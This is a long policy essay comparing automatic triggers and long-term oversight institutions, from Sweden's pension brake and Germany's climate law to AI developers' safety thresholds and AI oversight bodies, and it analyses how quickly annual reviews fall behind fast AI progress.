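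Swedish politicians evidently still like automatic rules. In August 2025 they agreed to raise pensions automatically when the system has a lasting surplus, though they could have decided on each increase themselves and taken the credit. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange rapport 2025* calls this mechanism an accelerator. According to the pensions magazine IPE, the resulting law makes part of the surplus available once the balance ratio exceeds 1.15.

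### Pension rules that politicians switched off

About two thirds of OECD countries, most of them rich, adjust pensions automatically in some way, according to the OECD's *Pensions protected during COVID-19 pandemic but ageing challenges persist*. Some link the retirement age to life expectancy, and others adjust benefits or contributions. The OECD thinks such rules can produce changes that are less erratic, more transparent and fairer between generations than those politicians make case by case. But the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance* finds that governments have sometimes suspended or abolished these rules to avoid the cuts and later retirement they required.

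A 2013 Spanish law limited the yearly pension increase to 0.25% while the system was in deficit. Prices were hardly rising at the time, so pensioners lost little and the rule attracted little opposition. When inflation returned, the limit reduced what a pension could buy each year. Pensioners demonstrated in large numbers in early 2018, the government granted bigger increases, and Parliament formally abandoned the rule in 2021. A second Spanish rule, which would have reduced new pensions as life expectancy rose, never took effect. Slovakia linked its retirement age to life expectancy, capped the age in 2019, and restored the link three years later.

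Suspending a rule can also make the next decision harder. From 1997, a US formula limited doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. Congress let one fee cut take effect in 2002, then passed 17 measures to prevent later cuts. The postponed cuts accumulated until the formula required a cut of more than 20% at once, and Congress repealed the formula in 2015.

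In an OECD chapter on these mechanisms, De Tavernier recommends that governments seek wide political agreement before introducing one, and that it should not reduce the real value of pensions already being paid. Sweden followed the first recommendation but not the second. Five parties with most of the seats in Parliament had agreed on the reform in the 1990s and kept a joint group to look after it, so any of them that attacked the brake in 2010 would have been attacking its own agreement. In Spain, one party had passed the 2013 law with its own majority, so the others were free to campaign against it.

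### Germany's climate law

Germany tried an automatic trigger in climate policy, a problem much less like bookkeeping. Its climate law of December 2019 set yearly emissions limits for sectors such as transport, buildings and industry. The federal environment agency published each sector's emissions every March, and an independent council of experts checked the figures. If a sector had exceeded its limit, the responsible ministry had three months to present an immediate programme to bring it back on course.

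For the first two years the procedure ran more or less as written. The buildings sector missed its limit for 2020, and in 2021 the government put more money into subsidies for efficient buildings. But in 2022, after transport had also missed its limit, the transport ministry offered a programme so weak that the council declined to examine it in detail. A motorway speed limit would have been one of the quicker remedies, but the minister's party, the liberal FDP, had ruled it out.

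In 2023 the governing coalition agreed to change the law but did not adopt the new programmes that the law still required. Environmental groups sued, and in November a Berlin court ordered the government to produce them. The government appealed. In April 2024 the transport minister warned that, without a change in the law, he might have to ban driving at weekends. Parliament passed the amendment later that month.

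Under the 2024 version, the government has to act only if projections show two years in a row that total emissions up to 2030, across all sectors, will overshoot the limit. There is a reasonable case for this, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever sector emits it, and one year's figure can depend on the weather or a pandemic. Transport, for example, met its limit for 2020 largely because people stayed at home. The change also meant that no individual minister had to answer for a particular failure. In 2024 the council of experts expected an overshoot. In 2025 it narrowly did not, so the two-year count started again and the government did not have to act.

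The German trigger kept transport emissions on the agenda, with a new argument every spring and a court case, but it had much less effect on policy. It led to a request for a plan, which an unwilling ministry could answer with a bad one, whereas Swedish officials carry out their required action by doing a multiplication. A trigger that requires someone to devise a response still depends on the political will it was meant to make unnecessary.

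We should be careful about generalizing from a handful of cases, especially since the Swedish and German rules differ in almost every way. But the comparison suggests that a trigger lasts longer if several parties own it, the action needs no further decision, the cost comes in small steps shared by many people, and there is an automatic way back.

### Triggers in AI

The EU AI Act already contains one legal trigger for AI. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers count the calculations themselves, but the total is fairly hard to hide because electricity bills and chip orders provide a record of computing power. However, the total is only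 a rough guide to what a model can do, because developers can make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers people, which does not count as training.

Thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks are closer to the real concern because they describe abilities, but they are much weaker as rules. The table compares the Swedish brake with two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. One is from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the other is the higher of two levels for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025).

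| | Swedish brake | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Assets below liabilities | Double the earlier rate of AI progress, plausibly because of AI | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Who measures it | A state agency | The company | The company |
| What must follow | Slower indexation | Work on security, monitoring and testing, with public reports | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
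| Who can change the rule | Parliament | The company's board | The company |

Both companies also have an alternative test. Anthropic's is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and OpenAI's is whether it has a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI's threshold for research speed is much higher than Anthropic's, but reaching it triggers a more drastic response. Once research runs five times as fast, a company that waits several months to be sure makes more than a year of progress at the old speed in the meantime. Anthropic's lower threshold gives earlier warning but requires less of the company, so it isn't obvious which framework is stricter.

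Anthropic's doubling is more demanding than it may sound, because it means two years of normal progress in one. If normal progress is a ninefold increase in effective computing power in a year, the doubled rate is an 81-fold increase. The earlier rate must also have lasted for at least three generations of models, and the company must think that continuing the trend will probably lead to further acceleration.

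### What Anthropic's threshold set off

Anthropic announced in November 2026, in the prospectus for its share offering, that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. On 10 November it included the announcement and dropped a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

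The policy sensibly allows the company to act on what it will "observe or expect", because benchmark results describe research that has already happened, and a rule that waits for them will tend to take effect late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The public learned of the determination from a document that securities law requires, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

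At this threshold, the policy says that Anthropic will:

- complete ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and AI systems
- test its models' behaviour systematically, partly by looking at their internal workings
- get better at breaking its own safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to find weaknesses
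- publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer

Some of this work was under way or finished before November. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the security projects, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal for finding weaknesses in the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as completed on 6 October. People may have prepared early because the threshold acted as a deadline, but it is equally possible that the company would have done the same work without one. After the announcement, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

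The policy does not require a pause at this point. It requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals: when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all the competitors at this level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. On 30 November the company's chief executive announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such steps as voluntary. The delay was a larger step than anything in the list above, and although the threshold may well have influenced the company's leaders, the decision was theirs under the policy.

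The provisions on outside review also have a gap. A full review is compulsory if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic based its determination on future models, and it had written the day before that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The company could therefore have met its threshold without having any model that requires the compulsory review. The list's general promise of an outside reviewer would still apply, but it includes fewer details about what the reviewer must see.

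### A threshold that kept moving

The rule has changed several times since Anthropic first published its policy in 2023:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development. An older threshold, for AI that can copy itself and adapt, now leads to more testing instead of stricter safeguards |
| March 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatic acceleration |
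| February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy and drops the commitment to pause |
| April 2026 | Specifies that doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, and that a doubling of researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing |

The February change was the most important. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set required safeguards for each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not keep risk acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger" and reports an executive's argument that a company should not bind itself while competitors race ahead. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued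 for the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake from the start. The same post criticises the company for abandoning a promise not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic had admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower research threshold. The commitment thus disappeared when it was becoming more likely to impose a burden, much as the Spanish pension rule did. That doesn't prove that the burden was the reason. The argument about competitors would be just as strong if the threshold were far away, though Anthropic would have less need to make it.

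The two later changes were more technical. Both ruled out interpretations that would have made the threshold easier to meet, and the July version took effect a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed it. Anthropic published its reasons for each change, and they are respectable. For example, if AI doubles researchers' output but progress still slows for other reasons, the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect has not begun. The company concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

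Sweden also changed its formula when the brake was about to reduce pensions, but the change needed a vote in Parliament, whose members had to face pensioners and workers at the next election. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. This is a stronger check than most companies have, but it is much weaker than a law, and the trust cannot veto changes to the policy.

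A law would also address the argument about competitors, since it would apply to all of them. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry would be for third parties to oversee every relevant developer. A legislature could begin by letting companies define the threshold for now, but having someone else do the measuring and requiring a public explanation before any change that makes the threshold harder to meet.

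### Crude values, gaming and consent

Any single number will sometimes be misleading. Sweden's pension brake came on in 2010 mainly because share prices had crashed two years earlier, although the economy was growing strongly again by the time pensions fell. The usual remedy is to average the number over time, which makes the rule slower to respond.

Suppose a law requires a company to bring back full human review if its reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors in a quarterly test. Each test contains 290 errors, and the reviewers' true catch rate is steady at 72%. Chance alone would push the result below 70% about one time in five, so the company would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If the law required two bad quarters in a row, that chance would fall to about 11%. A real drop to 60% would still almost certainly trigger the rule, but three months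 later. That delay would matter little for a pension system, but in AI it could be a large part of the time available.

Gaming is a more serious worry, because people have a reason to manipulate a number once it has consequences. From 2004, English hospitals had to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and suspiciously many patients left the department in the last few minutes before the limit. Yet Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later found that the target had shortened waits and reduced deaths, so a rule can evidently do good even while people are gaming it. How much good it does depends on who holds the data. An AI developer that measures its own progress has many more ways to influence the result than a hospital timing its patients, because it can choose which benchmarks to count, which period to treat as normal, and when to test.

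The democratic objection to automatic rules has some merit. Those who vote for a rule may be out of office when it takes effect, and those it burdens may never have agreed to it. But doing nothing can also impose burdens that nobody voted for. American Social Security has no balancing rule, so under present law its retirement benefits would fall in one large step when the reserves run out. Most pensioners would probably prefer the Swedish system, which makes smaller cuts sooner. Legislators can also repeal a trigger whenever they like, but they have to do so openly, whereas without one they can let a problem grow by not scheduling a debate.

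A good law could let legislators suspend a rule without making it easy. The OECD accepts that suspending an adjustment may be necessary, for instance to protect people on low incomes, but says that governments should then have a concrete plan for covering the cost. An AI law could also require a plan. Legislators could hold a recorded vote to suspend a requirement for human review, but only for up to six months and only if they said what would protect people in the meantime. The requirement would return when the suspension expired, even if legislators had forgotten about it.

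## What keeps these institutions alive when politics turns against them?

Legislators create standing bodies and legal duties so that work on a problem will outlast their own interest in it. Sooner or later many of these arrangements meet a government that would rather do without them. Seven cases are especially relevant:

| Body or duty | Founding decision | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
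| US Office of Technology Assessment | Act of Congress, 1972 | About $22 million a year | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Amendment to the law on parliament, 2001 | A small office in parliament | Parliament appointed no successor in 2006 and repealed the law in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Amendment to the ombudsman law, 2007 | About 35 staff | Became a deputy to a general ombudsman in 2012 |
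| UK National Infrastructure Commission | Ministers' decision, 2015 | A few million pounds a year | Ministers merged it into a new government unit in 2025 |
| US National Climate Assessment | Act of Congress, 1990 | Several hundred authors, mostly unpaid | The administration dismissed the authors in 2025 |
| Australia's Climate Change Authority | Act of Parliament, 2011 | 32 staff in 2012–13, 10 in 2022 | Survived an attempt at abolition |
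| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Act of the Welsh parliament, 2015 | £1.6 million a year | Still at work |

These seven cases are a small, hand-picked sample. They are well known because somebody attacked them or because admirers write about them, so the sample leaves out bodies that closed unnoticed and bodies that politicians never attacked. The cases can show that a proposed safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often it works.

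### Closing a body without repealing its law

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames its closure on Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker after the Republicans won the House in 1994. The new majority also wanted to show that it would cut its own spending first, and the office was an easy target because its studies often took more than a year, too long for a member who had to vote the next month. Congress stopped paying for it. The 1972 law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it just by funding it, but has not done so in thirty years.

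Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from ministries and comment on bills, which sometimes delayed a bill. Members of parliament complained about the cost and his interference in their work. When his term ended in 2006, they left the post empty, and four years later they repealed the law that created it.

Hungary's ombudsman for future generations investigated complaints from the public about environmental damage. In 2010 the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority, enough to write a new constitution, and it merged four ombudsmen into one office. The ombudsman for future generations has been a deputy in that office since 2012, with fewer staff and less freedom to act alone.

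In Britain, the Conservative chancellor George Osborne set up the National Infrastructure Commission to look as far as thirty years ahead. His government considered establishing it in law but dropped the idea. In April 2025, Labour ministers merged it with a body that oversaw big projects because they wanted planning and delivery in one place. This is the mildest of the five closures, since the ministers were not hostile to long-term planning. But the country lost an adviser that could criticise the government's plans from a distance, and Parliament did not have to vote on the merger.

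A 1990 law requires the US government to assess the effects of climate change at least every four years. In April 2025, the Trump administration dismissed nearly 400 people who were working on the sixth edition. The legal duty remained, and a court had enforced it before. In 2007, when George W. Bush's administration was years late, a federal judge ordered it to produce the assessment, and it did so the following year. But lawsuits take time, and a judge can't easily ensure that the resulting report is good.

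Hungary is the only one of the five cases where the decisive step was a new law about the body's powers. In the other four, the people in charge used the budget, a vacancy, a reorganisation or the dismissal of the authors. Protecting a body only against repeal leaves most of these routes open.

### Two that survived

Australia's Climate Change Authority advises on emissions targets and reviews climate policies. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition came to power in 2013 promising to scrap the carbon tax, and it also wanted to abolish the Authority. Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]* describes the bill as part of a package of 11. The bill would have handed several of the Authority's reviews to the minister. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 25 2013–14* warned that this might make climate policy look less transparent.

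The first attempt failed in the Senate by 38 votes to 32, according to Regfollower. The government later needed the votes of a small party led by the businessman Clive Palmer. The Conversation's *Ignored by the government, shrunk by resignations* recounts that he agreed to repeal the carbon tax but not to abolish the Authority, and that the government extended the Authority's funding at his request. The Authority had outlived the main policy it was created to advise on.

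The Climate Change Authority survived, but for several years it was much weaker. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *2022 Election commitments report* (2022) puts its staff at 10, down from 32 a decade earlier. In 2021 Scott Morrison's government made a former gas company executive its chair, and *What's next for the Climate Change Authority* (2022), from the left-leaning Australia Institute, argues that Morrison distorted its role "beyond recognition". Labor restored that role in November 2022, within six months of winning an election. It could do this quickly because the Authority still existed in law.

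The Authority is again prominent enough to have powerful critics. In September 2026 the newspaper group News Corp was attacking its report on misinformation, according to Hannam's *Climate Authority's "misinformation" report hit a nerve at News Corp* (2026). The Authority continues to issue warnings, but policy is still well short of what they call for. That November it said that emissions had to fall by 25 to 30 million tonnes a year for Australia to meet its targets. They had fallen by 6.2 million tonnes in the year to June. Xinhua's *Australia not on track to meet 2030 or 2035 emissions reduction targets* (2026) reports that the government expects a cut of 48% by 2035, against a target of 62% to 70%.

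The Welsh commissioner has faced less difficulty. The Well-being of Future Generations Act requires 55 public bodies to set objectives for the long-term well-being of Wales, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). The commissioner advises these bodies and monitors their progress. For the 2026 election, the Welsh Conservatives (2026) promised to abolish the post and the office, which they listed as wasteful spending. They did not win, and the new government is led by Plaid Cymru, whose manifesto promised to review the Act with the commissioner. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, will serve until 2030, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026).

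Walker is willing to challenge the government that funds his office. In October 2026 he publicly urged it not to "take Wales backwards" with its M4 motorway plans (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). He has also called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales. But in *Fit for the Future?*, a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, concluded that the way the office is funded undermines its formal reviews of public bodies, and suggested that parliament should appoint and fund the commissioner directly. One witness told the committee that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

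The Welsh office may be safe partly because it obstructs so little. The Caerphilly Observer reports testimony that the Act "lacks teeth", whereas Israel's commissioner could delay a bill and lost his office. But weakness does not guarantee survival, since ministers closed the National Infrastructure Commission even though it had no power to stop anything either.

### The Climate Change Act under attack

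Britain's Climate Change Act is the most important current test. In 2008, 131 Conservative MPs voted for it and five against. In October 2025 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. On 27 November 2026 she announced that every Conservative candidate at the next election, including sitting MPs, must sign a "covenant" committing them to repeal (Self 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*). Reform UK, which was leading the polls when Badenoch first promised repeal, has also promised to "ditch net-zero".

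The Commons voted on the seventh carbon budget between those two announcements, on 24 June 2026, and approved it by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows how far the parties had moved apart:

| Party | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 264 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrats | 50 | 0 |
| Conservatives | 0 | 85 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 6 |
| Others | 15 | 2 |

The order limits emissions to 535 million tonnes over the five years from 2038, according to the energy secretary's statement (Miliband, 2026). A day before the Commons vote, the House of Lords passed a motion regretting the order's likely effect on energy prices and industry, by 61 votes to 60 (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). Such a motion embarrasses a government but doesn't stop the order.

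The timing of the vote suggests that a statutory date can keep ministers from putting off a decision. Keir Starmer had just resigned as prime minister, as Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) notes, and a war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. Katie White, the minister who opened the debate, told MPs that "there is always a temptation to focus on the immediate crisis", according to Westminster Brief's *Climate Change* (2026). Ministers could easily have justified a delay if they had been free to choose the date, but the Act required a decision by the end of June, and they met the deadline. The vote's effect on emissions in 2038 is much less certain, because Britain will hold at least two general elections before then.

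The general election due by August 2029 threatens the Climate Change Act more than the repeal bill already before Parliament. UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026) lists that bill as a presentation bill from the Conservative backbencher Christopher Chope. It did not come from the annual ballot, and Westminster Brief's *Climate and Nature Bill* explains that only ballot bills have a realistic chance among those individual MPs introduce without government support. After the election, a government with a Commons majority could repeal the Act in the ordinary way. The Lords could delay repeal by about a year, and by convention they do not block what a governing party promised in its manifesto. The remaining obstacle would be Conservative MPs who might rebel, and Badenoch's covenant is aimed at them.

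### What seems to protect a body

People who design long-term institutions usually recommend establishing them by statute. On this evidence, a statute helps mainly when power is divided. It prevented abolition in Australia because the government had no majority in the Senate, but it was no obstacle in Hungary, where one party could rewrite the constitution. A statute also leaves a legal basis for reviving an institution, as happened in Australia, though the law behind the American technology office has gone unused for decades.

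These seven cases show how effectively opponents can use the budget against an institution. None of the seven had a guaranteed income, so the cases cannot show whether protected money would have saved any of them. The Dutch Delta Fund, which pays for flood defences, has money set aside by law, but it has not faced a similar attack.

Initial support from all parties is a surprisingly poor guide to whether an institution survives. The Office of Technology Assessment had that support and still closed. Australia's Authority survived, although Labor and its allies created it against conservative opposition. Carbon Brief describes how the British consensus formed. David Cameron campaigned for a climate law to improve the Conservatives' image, and a Labour minister remarked that his party could not be the only major one against it. The parties agreed because they were competing for the same voters.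 The Conservatives now compete with Reform UK for voters who dislike net zero, which gives them an electoral reason to oppose it. Claire Coutinho wrote of her government's "unwavering commitment" to its emissions targets when she was energy secretary, but eighteen months later, in opposition, she was denouncing the Act as central planning.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after they passed. He found that reforms last when they break up the old arrangements and give people reasons to invest in the new ones. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and later abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes. New airlines emerged that depended on open competition, which made it very difficult to restore the old regulation. The tax reform of 1986 closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but no organised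 group had much to gain from keeping the tax code simple, and Congress soon began adding new breaks.

Some of the Climate Change Act's defenders have a financial interest in it. Murray's *'A reckless decision': Conservatives pledge to repeal Climate Change Act* reports that business groups joined environmentalists in attacking the pledge. A motion against repeal on the UK Parliament website, with 25 signatures, cites an industry worth over £83 billion that employs nearly a million people. But a wind farm needs its contract most, so a government could repeal the Act, honour existing contracts and alienate only some of these defenders. The committee is more exposed, because hardly anyone earns a living from its reports.

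An institution might also be more likely to survive if the opposition finds it useful. Opposition MPs quote the Climate Change Committee disproportionately often, and any party that expects to lose power one day has a reason to keep an independent critic of the government in place. Palmer's bargain partly fits this idea, but the British Conservatives are a clear counterexample. They are in opposition and could quote the committee's criticisms against Labour every week, yet they want to repeal the Act that created it, presumably because they expect the Act to hinder them in office more than it helps them now.

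None of the five explanations accounts for all the cases. Most plausibly, an institution survives when its opponents lack the votes to close it, which depends more on elections than on anything its designers control. Designers can, however, increase the number of people who must agree before it closes.

### How secure are the AI bodies?

By this standard most AI bodies are fragile:

| Body or duty | What it rests on | Who could end it |
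|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A decision of the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary |
| UK AI Security Institute | A ministerial decision | Ministers |
| EU AI Office | A European Commission decision, with tasks set out in the AI Act | The Commission could reorganise it, but EU legislators would have to remove the tasks |
| South Korea's AI safety institute | A law in force since January 2026 | The national assembly, though a minister oversees the institute |
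| Safety duties in California, New York and Illinois | State laws | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them |
| UN scientific panel on AI | A General Assembly resolution | The General Assembly |

The American centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order from President Biden. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the institute's name. He told it to work with companies on voluntary testing, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules he considered burdensome. It kept testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

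The institute outlived the president who created it, which is in one sense a success. It did so by moving towards subjects the new administration cared about, much as its British counterpart did when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name the same year. Influential people press for work on national security threats, but few press for work on the erosion of oversight, so a body can easily drop that work in order to survive. A list of which bodies are still open would not show this loss.

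Congress could protect these institutions by statute, and the House draft that would authorise money for a federal AI standards centre is a partial step, but Congress may no longer be able to protect a regulator as it once could. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) favours an AI commission of perhaps five members whom the president could not dismiss at will. He reports that the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others, so he thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress has the authority to make the commission independent. As a fallback, a president could publicly promise to remove members only for good cause. Sunstein thinks this promise could still be important, although nobody could enforce it.

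Other protections do not depend on who can fire an agency's leaders. Congress can write duties with deadlines into law, such as the report on AI risks that Sunstein would require within 90 days of the commission's creation, and a court can order an agency to carry them out, as one did in 2007. Congress can also assign the monitoring to its auditor, GAO. The president has no legal power to dismiss GAO's head, who serves a fifteen-year term. GAO could not regulate companies, but it could report when a regulator had stopped doing its job. States can create independent agencies under their own constitutions, though Congress could override the rules those agencies enforce.

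Patashnik's argument suggests looking at who would lose if an AI law were repealed. Within a few years, some firms should depend on income from the audits that Illinois will require. Those firms would probably lobby against repeal, which a commission's handful of staff cannot do. The firms would also have reason to defend the most profitable paperwork, whether or not it was useful, so the state would have to keep control of what an audit must test.

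### The case against making these bodies hard to remove

People put up with losing an election partly because they can win the next one and change the law back. A legislature that makes its own policy hard to undo denies later voters a power it has just used. It will usually do this when its side is strongest. If Downs is right about when governments create agencies, that is also when people are most alarmed and know least about the problem. Specialists do not agree even on how to measure human oversight of AI, so a law that is hard to change could lock in early guesses for decades.

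An appeal to future generations makes this worse, because nobody can check it. People not yet born cannot vote a commissioner out or complain that he has misjudged what they want. Some of them might prefer the faster growth or better medicine that a cautious rule had delayed. Meanwhile, living voters get limited say. Cooper (2026) reports in *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget* that MPs would get half a day to debate the seventh carbon budget, which will bind governments until 2042. Building up groups that profit from a law may be the least democratic method, since it makes the law harder to change and does not require persuading anybody.

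Much of this objection is right, but it applies to stronger protection than any of these bodies has had. An ordinary parliamentary majority can repeal the Climate Change Act. Badenoch has said she will repeal it, her candidates must endorse that pledge, and voters can decide. The objection is much weaker against rules that stop a government from closing a body by stealth. When ministers merge an office or leave a post vacant, there is no debate and voters often don't hear about it, so requiring an open vote gives them more control.

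Inaction can bind later voters too, sometimes more firmly than a statute. They can repeal a law, but they cannot vote away the carbon dioxide already in the air. If companies lose the people who know how to check AI systems, a parliament that wants human oversight back may find that nobody can provide it for years. In the argument about gradual disempowerment, people lose the ability to change course at all. A body that warns them early therefore protects the choices of later majorities. This is a good argument for bodies that measure, publish and demand an answer, but not for putting a particular safety rule beyond the reach of an ordinary vote, because the people who wrote the rule may have been wrong.

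An AI law could respect that limit and still make it harder for a government to shut down the oversight body quietly. A simple majority could abolish the body, but only in a recorded vote and after the government had published a plan for who would take over its measurements. If a government left the head's post empty for six months, the legislature could fill it. Israel's commission had no such rule, and it stopped working four years before anyone voted to end it.

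## Can institutions with yearly cycles keep up with AI?

An institution can survive every attempt to close it and still be too slow to keep up with AI. Governments developed most of these designs for problems that unfold over decades. A dam changes little between ten-yearly inspections, and a pension shortfall is visible years in advance. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace its best model more than once between the printing of an annual report and a minister's reply to it.

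*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that the EU AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend. It warns that if AI speeds up its own development, rules could be obsolete within months of taking effect.

A late report can also do harm by reassuring people. Suppose it correctly finds that a risk was low when the data were collected. Ministers quote the finding as if it were current, reply on time, and move on. Without the report, somebody might have kept asking about the risk. A punctual yearly review could then be worse than none, because it lets a government feel that it is dealing with the matter.

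Institutions on a much shorter cycle can also fall behind. The risk report that Anthropic published in mid-August 2026 covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this gap of about a month would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR did not publish its doubts about the report's section on automated research until 5 November, sixteen weeks after the reporting period ended and five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research.

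### Counting the delay

For an annual report that a government has to answer, the delay has three parts:

1. A change can happen at any time of year, so on average it waits six months for the next edition.
2. Perhaps three more months pass between the data and the printed report. METR's review of four AI companies took about that long in spring 2026. It began gathering information in late February and published in mid-May, and the companies' approval of what it could disclose took up April, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of the exercise.
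3. The government's reply takes about four months. Britain's reply to the Climate Change Committee's report of June 2025 came in late October.

That makes 13 months. If the thing being measured doubles at a steady rate, it grows in that time by

growth = 2^(delay / doubling time)

Over the average 13 months between a change and the reply, METR's time horizon grows about 3.6-fold (2^(13/7)) if it doubles every seven months, as in the original trend, and about 9.5-fold (2^(13/4)) if it doubles every four months, which is closer to recent measurements. If the best model could handle eight-hour tasks when the change occurred, the best model at the time of the reply could handle tasks of about 29 hours on the slower trend and 76 hours on the faster one. A change that just misses one edition waits 19 months, during which the time horizon grows about 27-fold at the faster rate.

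A quarterly review cuts the average wait for the next edition to six weeks, but the other two stages may stay as they are:

| Arrangement | Average delay in months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Quarterly, same time to print and reply | 1.5 + 3 + 4 = 8.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Annual, one month to print and one to reply | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
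| Quarterly, one month to print and one to reply | 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

An annual report that people write and answer quickly is slightly better than a quarterly one handled at the usual speed. It also takes much less work, so a legislature that wants to act sooner should probably shorten the reply deadline before it asks for more frequent reports.

The faster timetable is realistic for the experts. METR's staff finished their work at Anthropic on 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny, and published a week later. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, read the public version and concluded within a day that Anthropic's threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Ministers have to consult other departments and find money, so within a month they may only be able to reply with their next steps.

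These multiples apply to quantities that double. Labour's share of income moves by a point or two in a year, so a 13-month delay hardly matters. Oversight erodes at a speed somewhere between the two. Yu and colleagues measured a rise in approvals among code reviewers that took about seven months, so the whole shift could have happened between two annual reports.

Steady growth is also easy to correct for. If everyone knows that a figure doubles every seven months, the report can include a projection next to the measurement, but the projection will be wrong if the rate changes. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four just after the data came in, the projection would be too low by a factor of about 1.7 when the minister replied seven months later. A yearly cycle is therefore most dangerous when progress is speeding up, and as of late 2026 there is good evidence that it is speeding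 up.

### What forecasters expected in November 2026

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which changed many forecasts. Two of its other findings matter for anyone planning a review. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

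The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They used several methods:

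| Method | Date for the AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
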